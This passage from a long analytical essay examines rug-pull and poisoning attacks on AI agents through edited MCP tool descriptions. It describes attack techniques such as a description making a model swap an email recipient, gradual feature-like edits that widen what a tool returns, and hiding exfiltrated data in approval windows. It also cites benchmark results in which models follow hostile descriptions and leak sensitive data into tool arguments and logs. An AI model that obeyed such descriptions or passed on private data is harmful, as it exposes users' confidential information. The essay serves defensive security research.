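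The earlier version of the paper nevertheless reports lower block rates for poisoning than for rug pulls: 0.60, 0.49 and 0.42. If the model cannot detect when a description was changed, the difference must come from something else, such as the wording or the checks around the model. Running the same altered descriptions under both labels would show which. A test closer to a real rug pull would let the agent use the approved tool first, change the description during the session, and then compare the agent's behaviour with its behaviour in a session that had the altered text from the start.

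The timing of a change matters to a defence that stores the approved text. Of the paper's three defences, only the signature check on descriptions can detect a change in a provider's text. The others are a second model that reads each description before the main model does, and simple rules that filter risky behaviour. With all three on, unsafe calls fell from as much as 36% to 15%, and the block rate rose to 74%.

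That improvement may not carry over to rug pulls, because in the earlier version Jamshidi and colleagues tested the defences only on poisoning, with GPT-4. The second model, as the only added defence, raised the block rate from 41.2% to 63.6%. But elsewhere in the same version, GPT-4 blocked 60% of poisoning attempts with no added defence, so the size of the benefit depends heavily on which baseline is right.

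It is also hard to establish how often the models block harmless tools. The earlier version reports that they blocked between 3% and 10% of calls to these tools. Another table lists a false-positive rate above 90% and describes nearly all harmless calls as blocked. That table's formula subtracts the block rate from one, so the reported rate appears to be the share of harmless calls that went through.

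The trials are deliberately simple. They use synthetic descriptions, and the permissive setting leaves out controls that a company might have. Jamshidi and colleagues acknowledge both limits and describe the permissive setting as a worst case. But the single-step format could understate the danger. If an agent makes 20 calls in a task, a reworded description has 20 chances to affect what it sends, and data from an early call can turn up in a later one. The test also records only whether the model made an unsafe call, not how much data the call contained.

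### Differences between models

*MCPTox* (2025) was the first large-scale measurement of description attacks. It gave models an ordinary request and a set of tools, one of which had a poisoned description. The test drew on 45 live MCP servers and 353 real tools, according to the *MCPTox* entry in Inspect Evals, a public collection of model tests. According to Syed and Yasaei's summary of the results, models refused in fewer than 3% of cases, and more capable models were often more susceptible.

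In a later rerun, Syed and Yasaei tested their ten models on 379 of the *MCPTox* cases and found attack success rates between 1.8% and 20.8%. On their own poisoning cases, the same models had rates of 16% to 73%. They attribute the difference to how they built their cases, which used a small, generic set of plainly named tools and conspicuous targets such as private keys. The models ranked in broadly similar order on both sets. A success rate from one test is therefore a poor predictor of what would happen in a particular company, but it can still help to rank models.

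*COPEX* tests more recent models with its own rug-pull attack, in which a tool's behaviour changes after the tool has gained trust. The attack succeeded in 56.3% of runs on average, but Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each resisted it in all 15 runs. Success rates against the other seven models ranged from 53.3% for GPT-5.5 to 93.3% for Llama-3.2, a small model that runs on a personal computer.

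In *COPEX*, the two Claude models had the lowest overall attack rates and the smallest models were not the safest, so these results do not support a simple rule that more capable models are easier to manipulate. The rule does have some logic, since a model that follows instructions well may also follow a hostile description well, and Jia and colleagues offer that explanation for some of their results.

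A model with a perfect score on 15 runs may still be vulnerable, especially as those runs cover only five scenarios. In 20% of runs, Sonnet 4.6 followed descriptions that altered the user's parameters. In another *COPEX* test, the server changed its list of tools after the session started. That attack succeeded against Opus 4.7 in 13.3% of runs, against Sonnet 4.6 in 46.7%, and against GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 and Grok 4.3 in every run.

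The rug-pull category in *COPEX* covers changes in a tool's behaviour, so the 56.3% is not a success rate for rewording alone. The paper uses "tool poisoning" to mean fabricating validation results to get past security checks, so its 26.7% success rate for that attack cannot be compared with the figures from *MCPTox*.

Asking a model to reflect before it acts made only a modest difference. Birhan and colleagues had four models critique their progress before each step, and the average success rate across six attacks fell from 85.0% to 81.7%. In four repeats of the experiment, only Sonnet 4.6 improved consistently. Jamshidi and colleagues found a larger effect in their earlier version, where GPT-4 blocked 78% of unsafe calls with a reflective prompt and 68% with a plain one.

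OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released successors to GPT-5.5, Opus 4.7, Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1. The GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.3 models in the other tests are even older.

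## Why small, feature-like edits pass review

Some organisations and clients check a tool's new description before the model can act on it. The reviewer may be a person, such as an administrator comparing two versions, or a program scanning the text for signs of an attack. Either one has to pick out a hostile edit from a steady flow of honest ones, and the hostile edit may have the same form and length as the rest.

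### How often servers change

The best counts come from the official MCP registry, a public catalogue where anyone can list a server. Each entry has a registry description of at most 100 characters, which covers the whole server and is separate from the tool descriptions that the model reads.

*Same Name, Different Server* is a census of the entire registry as of August 2026, covering 21,643 servers and 72,606 published versions. It could compare successive versions for the 8,900 servers that had more than one.

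| Change between versions | Share of the 8,900 servers |
| --- | --- |
| Any change to the registry description, packages or address | 51.1% |
| A silent change | 40.6% |
| A new registry description | 36.4% |
| A move to a different host | 4.2% |

In the census, a change is silent if the server's identifiers stay the same while its meaning or destination changes. Every rewritten description counts as silent, even one that only fixes a typo, so the 40.6% figure does not measure concealment.

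Among servers that changed at all, the median time to the first change was zero days, and the median gap between changed versions was one day. According to the census, a review at installation therefore typically describes a server that had already changed that day. This follows only for users who install a server on the day it first appears. Someone who installs it six months later may be reviewing text that changes much less often.

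In *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, Bharti (2026) followed the same registry from 30 April to 28 July 2026 and found slower change. Only 3.3% of registry descriptions changed within 30 days, and 6.9% within 89 days. The entries for three-quarters of the servers in Bharti's panel never changed at all. The two results are compatible because the census figure of 36.4% covers up to 11 months and leaves out servers with a single version, while Bharti counted every server present at the start of each period.

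Even when only a small share of a large registry changes, there is a lot of text to check. In the last 30 days of the panel, Bharti counted 38.7 description changes a day. This is about twice the rate you would expect from the 3.3% figure, because the daily count includes repeat changes and changes to servers that joined during the period.

Re-auditing only the servers that change most would save work but miss most later changes. Bharti ranked servers by their changes in an initial period and checked how many later changes a reviewer would catch by re-auditing the top 5%. The reviewer would catch about 20% of the already listed servers whose descriptions changed, and only about 10% of all servers whose descriptions changed.

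A server's history helps predict its next change. Descriptions that changed in the first half of the panel had a 13.8% chance of changing again in the second half, compared with 2.8% for the others. But only 5% of servers had an earlier description change to rank them by, so the watch list soon ran out of useful candidates. About half of the servers that changed had joined the registry after the ranking. An attacker's server would not be on the list if it was new or had gone months without a change.

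Neither the census nor the panel observed live tool descriptions. A provider can rewrite every tool description without touching the registry entry, or edit the entry's description without changing the tools. Both sets of figures therefore measure registry activity, which is only a proxy for how often the text that models read changes. *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* (2026) contacted remote servers directly, but only in June 2025, and its closer analysis covered seven open servers.

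### Routine edits take the same forms

In *MCPEvol-Bench*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) collected 515 servers from npm, with 9,273 versions in total, and compared the tool definitions in each server's first and latest versions. Developers had modified 32.5% of the original tools and removed another 22.1%. The servers also tended to gain tools, parameters and longer descriptions over time, so an edit that adds a clause to a description fits the usual pattern.

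The researchers sorted the changes into a catalogue of 18 patterns, two of which have the same definition. The six most common patterns were the same for npm packages as for servers on Smithery, a hosting platform. They include rewording a tool's description, rewording a parameter's description, adding an optional parameter and adding a new tool. Each of these could widen what the notes tool passes on:

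| Routine change | An honest reason for it | Possible effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reword the tool's description | Users cannot check the summaries | The model asks for source passages |
| Reword a parameter's description | The model writes vague requests | The model adds background from the conversation |
| Add an optional parameter | Users want summaries for a particular reader | The model names the reader and explains why they need it |
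| Add a new tool | Users want to search past meetings | The agent retrieves notes the user never mentioned |

The form of an edit therefore gives a reviewer very little evidence about its purpose, and the wording may give no more.

Advice on writing good descriptions encourages the same kind of edit. *From Docs to Descriptions* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 10,831 MCP servers and found that 3,093 did not describe what their tools return and 3,449 gave the wrong meaning for a parameter. When models chose between servers that did the same job, they picked the one whose description met the paper's quality standard 72% of the time, compared with 20% expected by chance. A provider who wants more use therefore has a good reason to add a sentence about what a tool returns. A reviewer who treated such sentences as suspicious would mostly flag providers who had improved their documentation.

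A reviewer could instead run the agent and look for changes in its behaviour, but honest edits also change behaviour. Liu and colleagues had a model write imitation updates for 123 servers, then tested 12 models on the old and new versions. One task was to find morning trains from Beijing to Shanghai. With the original tools, the agent passed the city names straight to the ticket tool and found all the trains. In the updated version, a parameter's description included a note that another tool could look up station codes. The agent called that tool first, then searched only for trains between two particular stations.

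No one intended harm in that example, but a few words about one tool led the model to call a second tool and change what it sent to the first, as a shadowing attack might. The effect was also common. After five rounds of updates, GPT-5.4's average task-completion score fell from 7.23 to 6.24 out of 10. An alarm for every edit that changed the agent's calls would flag many honest updates.

### What scanners catch

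The census also scanned the source code of 14,353 servers, using 31 text patterns to look for eight classes of weakness. It then checked 42 findings by hand in each of seven classes. Precision, the share of findings that were real, ranged from 0.93 for software dependencies without a fixed version to 0.17 for command injection, a flaw that lets an outsider run commands through a program's input. Of the 42 command-injection findings, 35 were false.

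A missing version number is visible in the text, but detecting command injection requires knowing what the program later does with a value. Feature-like edits to descriptions are probably also harder to catch, because whether "include relevant background" does damage depends on what is in the model's context at the time and who receives the result.

The scanner found no cases of the eighth class, tool poisoning. The census gives an upper bound of 0.027%, or about 1 server in 3,700. This is good evidence that crude poisoning is rare in the registry, but only weak evidence that quieter edits are rare. The scanner searched for orders to ignore earlier instructions, hide actions from the user or read credential files, and a line offering source passages contains none of these. With no findings to check, the author also could not measure the scanner's precision for poisoning.

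Even for crude poisoning, the bound may be too low. The scanner looked for it in tool definitions recovered from source code, and it recovered them from only 4,238 of the 13,051 repositories. If only those repositories count as checked, the same formula gives an upper bound of about 0.09%. A remote server can also send clients a description that appears nowhere in its public code.

Other scans have produced very different numbers. In *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol*, Li and Gao (2025) scanned servers from four other catalogues and found 18 with suspicious or vulnerable tool descriptions. In *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection*, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026) cite an earlier study that reported tool poisoning in 5.5% of 1,899 servers. These studies used different servers and different detectors, and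 according to the census, figures from scanners with unknown precision are not comparable.

Clients do little to check tool descriptions. In November 2025, Huang and colleagues connected seven clients to a server with poisoned tools. Five accepted the descriptions without any automatic check, and the other two, Cline and Gemini CLI, had only partial checks. Several attacks still failed because the model refused to follow the instructions. But these descriptions were easy to recognise because they used capitalised tags to draw the model's attention, and one named the private files it targeted. A calmly worded edit contains much less that the model or the client could recognise as an attack.

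### An illustration of the base-rate problem

Even a fairly accurate checker produces mostly false alarms if hostile edits are rare. The following example illustrates this and is not an estimate of how many attacks there are.

Suppose a checker reads all of the 38.7 description changes a day that Bharti counted, and 1 change in 10,000 is hostile, though nobody knows the real share. Suppose it catches 73% of hostile changes and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones. These rates come from tests by Jamshidi and colleagues, who measured blocked tool calls, not edits to descriptions.

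| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hostile changes | 38.7 × 0.0001 | 0.00387 a day, or one every 258 days |
| Hostile changes flagged | 0.00387 × 0.73 | 0.00283 a day, or one every 354 days |
| Harmless changes flagged | 38.7 × 0.9999 × 0.10 | 3.87 a day |
| Share of alarms that are real | 0.00283 ÷ (0.00283 + 3.87) | About 1 in 1,370 |

A security team could handle four alarms a day, but it would see only false alarms for almost a year before a real one arrived. A reviewer who dismissed every alarm without reading it would therefore be right more than 99.9% of the time. The real alarm might also look no different from the false ones.

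Catching every hostile change would improve these odds only slightly, to about 1 real alarm in 1,000. Cutting the false-flag rate from 10% to 1% would help more, raising the share to about 1 in 138. The result depends most on how rare hostile changes are assumed to be. If 1 change in 100 were hostile, about 1 alarm in 15 would be real even with a 10% false-flag rate, and reading the alarms would clearly be worthwhile.

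Suppose a single company uses 50 servers from the registry, and they change at the average rate Bharti measured. The company would see a new description about every ten days and a false alarm about every three months. It could easily read every change, but at the assumed share of hostile changes, it would wait more than 250 years for one, so its staff would have no experience of what an attack looks like.

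Attackers choose servers with valuable users, whereas the example assumes that hostile edits arrive at random. A company with something worth stealing should therefore expect more hostile edits than average. An attacker who can obtain the checker can also test different wordings before publishing one, which would lower the 73%.

### What approval windows show

People who approve tool calls often see much less text than a scanner does. In 2025, Li and Gao compared four clients (Cursor, Windsurf, Claude Desktop and Cline) and found two styles of server list. The simple style shows the server's name, connection status and an on/off switch. The complete style also shows each tool's description and parameters.

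When the agent called a tool, all the clients except Cline collapsed the parameters and result into a short summary by default. In one of Li and Gao's attacks, a poisoned description made the model replace the recipient of an email with the attacker's address. The user saw confirmation that the email had been sent, but not the address it was sent to.

Huang and colleagues found that Cline and Claude's command-line program showed tool descriptions on their configuration pages during set-up, but users typically could not see the full descriptions while the agent was using the tools. The approval windows in Claude Desktop and Cline contained all of a call's parameters, but users had to scroll sideways to read long values. (A table in the same paper rates Cline's display of parameters as high, which seems inconsistent with the scrolling.) The WhatsApp demonstration relied on this sideways scrolling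 to hide the stolen chats.

These tests used 2025 versions, and newer releases may show more. But the client asks for approval before the tool runs, so even a perfect display could show what the model is about to send but not what the tool will return.

In the notes tool example, a user who expanded the window would see Tuesday's date and a request for "the decisions, with source passages". An attentive user might wonder where "with source passages" came from. The window would not show that the description had changed, and the salary range would appear only in the result. To compare the new description with the old one, the user would need a saved copy of the old one or the earlier package.

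### One careful review and many quick ones

Users have a reason to read carefully when they first install a tool, because they are deciding whether to trust it. After that, they mostly see prompts about individual actions. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) examined five commercial agents from OpenAI and Anthropic in May and June 2026. The agents tended either to interrupt the user often or to have a model review actions automatically, with little explanation or user control. In its ordinary chat mode, ChatGPT asked for approval of every action covered by a permission setting, and the researchers found no way to approve actions in advance.

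Frequent prompts give users more chances to notice something odd, but users also get used to them. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said they became less careful over time and clicked through prompts they recognised. Some skipped the review when short of time. The paper cautions against reading repeated approvals as growing trust, because they may only reflect habit or fatigue.

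In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a paper on agents and file systems, user review contributed to the problem in 105 of 290 reports. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the prompt had not given the user enough information to decide. (Some reports must fall into both groups.) Because the reports cover only things that went wrong, they do not show how often users miss a problem, but they do show why a prompt can fail even when someone reads it. A request to run a set-up script looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains. Similarly, when asked to approve a call to the notes tool, the user recognises the name but cannot see what has changed in the tool.

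*Are AI-assisted Development Tools Immune to Prompt Injection?* (Huang, Huang and Milani Fard, 2026) describes a worse version of the problem in coding agents. The agent proposes a large batch of file edits that includes one malicious command, and the developer skims the list and approves everything.

This is a stronger argument against relying on a prompt for every call than against asking users about changed descriptions. At the registry's rate of change, the company with 50 servers would be asked about new wording only about once every ten days. Live tool descriptions may change more often, but users are much more likely to read a prompt that appears a few times a month than one that appears a few times an hour.

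### Gradual change by small steps

A provider can also spread a large change over several versions. Suppose the notes tool starts with a three-sentence summary, as before. The second version adds the name of the person who proposed each decision. The third adds a short quotation so readers can check the wording. The fourth extends the quotation to the whole passage, and the fifth includes related passages from earlier meetings.

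Each step has a sensible reason and adds only a few words to the description. By the fifth version, the tool returns the salary range, the manager's objection and material from meetings the user did not ask about. A reviewer who compares the fifth version with the fourth sees only the added phrase about earlier meetings. No one is asked to approve the full change from the first version to the fifth, so a team may accept it over four steps even if it would have refused it all at once.

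Each approved version also becomes the baseline for the next comparison. A reviewer can correct for this by keeping the first approved version and comparing every later one with it as well.

A series of edits would not look strange on a busy project, since the median gap between changed versions in the census was one day. It would stand out more on a less active project, and in Bharti's panel only 350 of 18,748 servers changed their registry entry ten times or more. An attacker who wanted to make changes gradually would do best to take over a tool that already changed often.

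In the known attacks, the postmark-mcp package and the server in Fogel's report each became harmful in a single step. Working gradually takes an attacker longer, and each new version gives someone another chance to object. Honest maintainers don't have these concerns, and they can reach the fifth version by granting one reasonable request after another. This may well be the more common way for a tool to end up sharing too much.

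### Asking what new data leaves

Reviewers may be asking the wrong question when they ask whether an edit looks malicious, because they have to guess the author's intentions from words an honest author could also have written. It should be easier to ask what additional data will leave under the new description and who will receive it. For the notes tool, original passages, including salary figures, will enter the conversation whoever wrote the edit, so the team can refuse it without accusing anyone.

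The question also improves the odds in the base-rate example, because edits that widen a tool's output are much more common than hostile ones. Suppose 1 change in 20 widens the output (again an invented figure) and the checker's two rates stay the same. More than a quarter of its alarms would then be real, compared with 1 in 1,370. The reviewer would see about ten real cases a week and stay in practice.

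A reviewer cannot always tell from a tool's description what data it will send out. A description that asks for "relevant context" could draw in almost anything, depending on the conversation. If only the code changes, there is no new wording to review. Even a reviewer who understands exactly what data will leave may approve the edit because the feature is useful.

Nobody appears to have tested why small, feature-like edits to tool descriptions pass review. In the closest test, *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) studied agent requests that look acceptable alone but complete something the user has forbidden. In their main example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a report. The agent then asks to send that report to the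 auditor, and the tool, recipient and file name in the request all look fine.

The researchers asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny such requests. Each person used one of four interfaces and made 12 decisions, half of them about unsafe requests.

| What the interface showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
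| The exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The user's original limits and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with their combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

The last interface came closest to prompting people to check what data would leave. In the invoice example, it showed that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that sending it would transfer those rows to the auditor. It did not label this a violation, so the volunteers had to judge for themselves.

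Most of the improvement came from showing people more facts. The benefit of also stating the effect is uncertain. After adjustment, volunteers who saw the statement approved 7.9 percentage points fewer unsafe requests than those who had the log, but the 95% interval runs from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. The statement did not help with violations that depended on a chain of steps, where volunteers approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either interface. This is discouraging for reviewers who face a series of small edits.

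The volunteers also had advantages that a reviewer of descriptions would lack. Both of the more detailed interfaces showed the user's limits, such as "summary totals only", whereas few teams write down what the notes tool must never return. The statements of effect were always correct because the researchers had prepared them, but the software that would have to detect such effects by itself caught 89.2% of 120 violations when Hossain and colleagues tested it. Half of the requests were also unsafe, which gave the volunteers good reason to stay alert.

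A direct test would show two groups of reviewers the old and new descriptions of real tools. One group would judge whether each edit looked malicious, and the other would identify what new data the tool would send out. To resemble real reviewing, the test would need to include very few hostile edits among a great many harmless ones.

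## How the extra data reaches logs and traces

A log can become unsafe without any change to the logging code. The code copies whatever a tool returns, but whoever wrote the log's rules (what to redact, who may read it and how long to keep it) based them on what they expected the tool to return.

Suppose a developer set up logging for the notes tool the week the team approved it. The developer saw three-sentence summaries in the few results they checked, and decided to record results in full so colleagues could investigate bad answers. A filter removed passwords and payment card numbers. Everyone in engineering could read the log, and the company kept it as long as its other application logs. These choices were reasonable for short summaries.

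After the provider rewords the description, the same line of code writes the original passages to the log, including the salary range and the manager's objection. Nobody has edited the logging code, so a colleague has nothing to review. The automated tests still pass, because their sample output is an old summary. Any engineer can now find the salary range with a text search, whereas previously only people who could open the meeting notes could see it.

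The log was never perfectly safe, because a summary could include a salary agreed in the meeting. That would have happened occasionally, but now it can happen every time the model requests source passages.

### One call, four records

Suppose the company built its own assistant, uses an outside monitoring service, and connects to a notes tool that its provider runs remotely. A single call can then leave copies in four places:

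| Record | What the second description can add | Who can typically read it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The client's log | The request for passages, and the passages themselves | The assistant's developers and support staff |
| The agent's trace | The same, plus any reasoning the model wrote about them | Engineers who investigate slow or failed runs |
| The monitoring service | A copy of the trace | Anyone with an account there, and some of the service's own staff |
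| The server's log | The longer request, and perhaps the passages returned | The tool's provider and its hosting company |

A trace is the stored, step-by-step record of an agent's run. In this set-up it passes through the company's systems to the monitoring service, where developers search it and chart its data. The company may have given accounts on that service to contractors or to staff in other departments, because for most software these records contain little more than timings and error messages.

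With a desktop client, the first log is usually on the user's computer. Few other people can read it until the user attaches it to a support request.

The server's log matters most if the provider is hostile. The provider's server could already read the meeting notes, so the salary range gives the provider no new information. But if a later description leads the model to add background from the user's mailbox to each request's arguments, an ordinary request log will store it, and the attacker needs no special code to collect it. If the provider is honest, the same log still exposes the mailbox text to support staff who had no reason to see it.

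### What monitoring records by default

Many companies collect traces with OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that publishes shared names for the data programs record. A trace consists of spans. Each span covers one operation, such as a model or tool call, and links to the operation that started it, so a developer can view the whole run as a tree.

For a tool call, OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* recommends recording some details and makes others optional:

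| Detail | Level | For the notes tool after the change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tool name | Recommended | The same name |
| Tool description | Recommended, if available | The new wording |
| Arguments | Opt-in | The request for source passages |
| Result | Opt-in | The summary, the passages and the speakers |

According to the conventions, both opt-in items may contain sensitive information, and monitoring software should not record the model's instructions, the user's messages or the model's output unless the user opts in. A trace that followed these defaults would record the agent's call to the notes tool but not the salary range. It might also include the new description, which would help an investigator because the call does not show which wording the model had read.

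The salary range therefore reaches a standard trace only if someone has turned on content recording. Developers have good reasons to do so, since timings alone rarely explain why an agent gave a bad answer. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 90 studies, found that agent logs commonly keep the inputs and outputs of each operation. Fewer logging systems record what permission allowed an action. An investigator might find the salary range in a log but no record of whether anyone had agreed to let the agent fetch it.

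OpenTelemetry describes three ways for developers to handle content. The default is to leave it out. Developers can also store it on the spans, which suits test systems or storage that already complies with privacy rules. For live systems that handle sensitive data, OpenTelemetry recommends putting the content in separate storage with its own access controls and keeping only a reference on the span.

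The third option limits who can read the passages, but it may store more of them than a team expects. Companies often keep only a sample of their traces to save money. Under the conventions, the code that uploads content to separate storage should run whether or not the sample includes a given trace. A company that keeps 1 trace in 100 could therefore upload the content of every conversation.

Switching off the recording of tool results may not keep the passages out of logs and traces either. The application adds each result to the conversation, which becomes the input to the next model call. If the team records model inputs, the passages appear in the record of that call and of every later call whose input still includes them. Some monitoring software shortens long messages, but it cuts by length, not content, so it could remove the salary range or just as easily keep it.

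#### Products that record more

Some products do not follow the OpenTelemetry defaults. TruLens, a tool for evaluating and monitoring agents, captures the description, input schema and arguments when a developer instruments an MCP call, according to its documentation, *MCP Instrumentation*. The trace would therefore include the notes tool's longer request. Arize, a monitoring company, displays tool inputs, outputs and retrieved documents in its interface once a trace contains them. Anyone with access to that page could read the passages without searching for them.

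Other software records agents from outside the application. Wang and colleagues describe AgentSight, which monitors an agent's exchanges with its model through the operating system, and another system that intercepts calls at a gateway between agents and their tools. An opt-in setting inside the application does not control what these systems keep, so a company that uses one has to check that system's settings separately.

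The conventions are also unfinished. OpenTelemetry's *Moved* directs readers to a separate repository for the generative-AI conventions. TrueFoundry, which sells software for running AI models, says that the new repository is still in development, that content capture remains opt-in there, and that support varies between programming languages. Two products that both advertise OpenTelemetry support may therefore record different data for the same call.

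### What the July 2026 protocol changed

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) revision of 28 July 2026 makes it easier to follow one call across several systems. When an application calls a tool, it can attach an identifier for the current trace to the request. The MCP proposal for this feature specifies three keys. "traceparent" and "tracestate" identify the trace and the caller's place in it, and "baggage" holds labels that the application passes along.

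According to Model Context Protocol (2026), a trace can then start in the user's application, follow the call through the client and the server, and continue into any service the server calls. A compatible monitoring system displays all of this as one tree. Previously, developers could usually see the client's side of a call but not what happened inside the server, according to OpenObserve, another monitoring vendor.

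The trace identifier does not carry the salary range. The baggage key could expose a customer's name or account number if a developer has stored one there, since its contents would travel to the tool's server with every call. The identifier matters mainly because it connects records that used to be separate. If the company runs the notes server itself and sends both sides' spans to one monitoring service, someone looking into a slow request can click from the user's question to the server's database query and see any content recorded along the way. An outside provider's spans normally go to the provider's own system, so neither the company nor the provider would see the other's spans.

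The same revision deprecates MCP's logging feature. The Agentic AI Foundation, which now hosts the protocol, describes the feature as log messages that the server sends to the client. The recommended replacements are OpenTelemetry and, for a server on the user's machine, the standard error stream, a text channel that programs use for diagnostic messages. The old feature will keep working in every version of the specification published within a year of this one.

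As long as developers keep using the old logging feature, a server that writes its results into its log messages can also send the passages to the client's log, even if the client does not record results itself. The July revision restricts this. According to the Model Context Protocol's changelog, the client now sets the log level on each request, and the server must not send log messages about a request that does not set one.

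This rule covers only what the server sends back to the client, so a server can still write anything to its own files or monitoring account. If the server runs on the user's machine and writes the passages to the error stream, the application that started the server may save them to a file. noze's *MCP 2026-07-28* (2026) points out that the previous revision has not been switched off, so some clients and servers will follow the older rules for a while.

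### Leaks that the user does not see

El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah (2026), in *AgentLeak*, measured how often agents leak sensitive data. They wrote 1,000 scenarios, split equally between healthcare, finance, law and corporate work. A typical scenario had 29 sensitive fields, of which the agent needed only three. An agent that schedules appointments, for example, needs the patient's name and preferences but not the diagnosis. The researchers counted a leak whenever a field the agent did not need appeared in a channel such as the final answer, a tool's arguments or a log.

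The main experiment covered final answers, messages between agents and shared memory. The researchers tested tool arguments and logs on a smaller sample of 100 scenarios on each of five models. Sensitive data appeared in the arguments in 62% of scenarios with GPT-4o-mini and 86% with Llama 3.3 70B, with the other three models in between. Rates were higher in the logs. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, the rate was 85% in the logs, compared with 74% in the arguments. The answers users saw contained almost no leaks.

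The logs had higher rates because they included the model's reasoning. A model might consider a patient's diagnosis while planning a call and then leave it out of the arguments, but the log would still contain it. Wang and colleagues found that fewer logging systems record reasoning than record inputs and outputs. A log without reasoning would probably have a rate closer to the rate for arguments. El Yagoubi and colleagues also set stricter rules for logs, restricting what could appear there even when the agent briefly needed the same data elsewhere, which may account for some of the difference.

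The near-zero rate for answers is far below the rate in the main experiment, where final answers leaked private details in 27.2% of runs with two agents, ranging from 3.3% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 47.5% for Mistral Large. The tasks in the smaller sample may have given the models less reason to mention private details in the answer. The sample shows that logs can contain private details even when the final answer does not, but its near-zero rate is not a reliable guide to how often answers leak in general.

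"Leak" also has a milder meaning in this benchmark than it usually does. El Yagoubi and colleagues mostly measured whether more data was shared than the task needs, which they distinguish from letting an unauthorised person see it. By their standard, the salary range leaks as soon as it enters the log. The leak becomes a breach of confidentiality when an engineer who should not know the range reads the entry.

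Most of this oversharing did not depend on an attacker. In the main experiment, messages between agents leaked data in 69.3% of harmless scenarios, compared with 70.6% under weak attacks and 66.3% under strong ones. The models seem to have passed on whatever context they had.

### Much less leakage when nobody asks

A second study, *Observable Channels, Not Just Storage* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), suggests that models are more careful than this. It used a small test built around a tool with access to five sensitive items. The data could leave through the tool's arguments in one version and through a tool result that the agent repeated to the attacker in the other. The researchers sent 30 requests to each of five models and repeated the set five times.

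Some of the requests pressed for the data, for example by demanding exact or verbatim text. The control requests kept the structure of the task but removed these demands. The table gives the share of trials in which at least one sensitive item leaked:

| Model | Arguments, data requested | Arguments, no request | Repeated result, data requested | Repeated result, no request |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
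| MiniMax-M2.5 | 28.0% | 2.7% | 36.7% | 6.7% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 26.7% | 1.3% | 37.3% | 0.7% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 30.7% | 0% | 40.0% | 0% |
| DeepSeek | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 99.3% | 0% | 100% | 2.0% |

Removing the request almost eliminated the leaks for every model, including the two that had leaked nearly every time. The exact rates are less reliable than this pattern. For example, Qwen's result for arguments varied so much between repeats that its standard deviation was larger than its average.

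GPT-4o was in both studies, so the choice of model cannot explain why one found so much more unrequested leakage than the other. The number of sensitive fields probably explains part of the difference, because even a small chance of leaking each field adds up over many fields. A typical *AgentLeak* scenario had 26 fields that the agent did not need, and exposing any one of them counted as a leak. If each field independently had a 4% chance of appearing in the arguments, at least one would appear in about 65% of scenarios, since 1 − 0.96²⁶ ≈ 0.65. At 7% per field, at least one would appear in about 85%. Models often paste a whole record at once, so the chances are not independent, and the true rate per field is probably higher.

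The counting methods also differed, since El Yagoubi and colleagues used a language model to detect paraphrases, while Huang and colleagues mostly looked for exact matches. The *AgentLeak* tasks were longer and closer to office work, so the agents had more chances to mention something they did not need to.

### A description that does ask

The notes tool's second description includes the kind of request that Huang and colleagues removed from their controls. It gives a model a reason on every call to ask for source passages or add private background to its arguments, which the model would otherwise have little reason to do. Together, the two studies suggest that an agent already overshares somewhat when its context holds a lot of private data, and that asking for a particular kind of data can make it share that kind far more often.

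The rates would probably be lower than those in the table, because the table's requests came from the user's side of the conversation. The models Syed and Yasaei tested followed hostile instructions less often in a tool's text than in the user's message. Scaling the table's lowest rate for arguments by the gap they measured in each of their two groups of models gives a crude estimate of about 14% to 21%, which is still several times the 0% to 3% that leaked without a request.

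Jia and colleagues provide better evidence that the extra data ends up in the tool call's arguments, since their malicious descriptions did include requests for data, and the model usually supplied it. Neither they nor Huang and colleagues measured what reached a log. But if the log records arguments in full, it will contain whatever the model sends to the tool.

The model's caution protects results even less, because a log of full results will contain the passages even if the model leaves them out of its answer.

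Neither experiment changed a tool's description midway through use. *AgentLeak* tested agents whose instructions and tools stayed the same, while Huang and colleagues compared different requests and did not study logs or traces. The connection to rug pulls is therefore an inference from the measured effect of asking for data and the way logging software works. All five models in *AgentLeak* date from 2024, and newer ones may share less.

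A small demonstration in *AgentLeak* comes closer to the case of a tool description written to collect extra data. It used an investment-advice system with three agents and a deliberately added compliance step, which told them to check the client's bank account number with a calculator tool. Four of the five models put sensitive items in the tool's arguments, and none leaked any in the final answer. The exception was GPT-4o, which sent nothing to the tool according to the results table, although according to the text all the models sent sensitive items. Each model ran the task only once, and the instruction came from the developers, but the false justification resembles what an attacker might write in a tool's description.

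### Why filters miss the new fields

Companies often filter their logs before storing them. One common filter removes the values of fields with particular names, such as "password" or "account_number". Another searches all the text for known formats, such as payment card numbers or the prefixes cloud companies use for access keys.

Both types can miss the notes tool's new output. The passages arrive in a field that did not exist when someone wrote the list of names. A salary range in meeting notes is a few words and numbers in a sentence, and the manager's objection, which is sensitive because of who said it and about whom, has no format at all. Wang and colleagues point out that the structured parts of an agent's log are mostly details such as the operation type and model name, while the content is largely free text.

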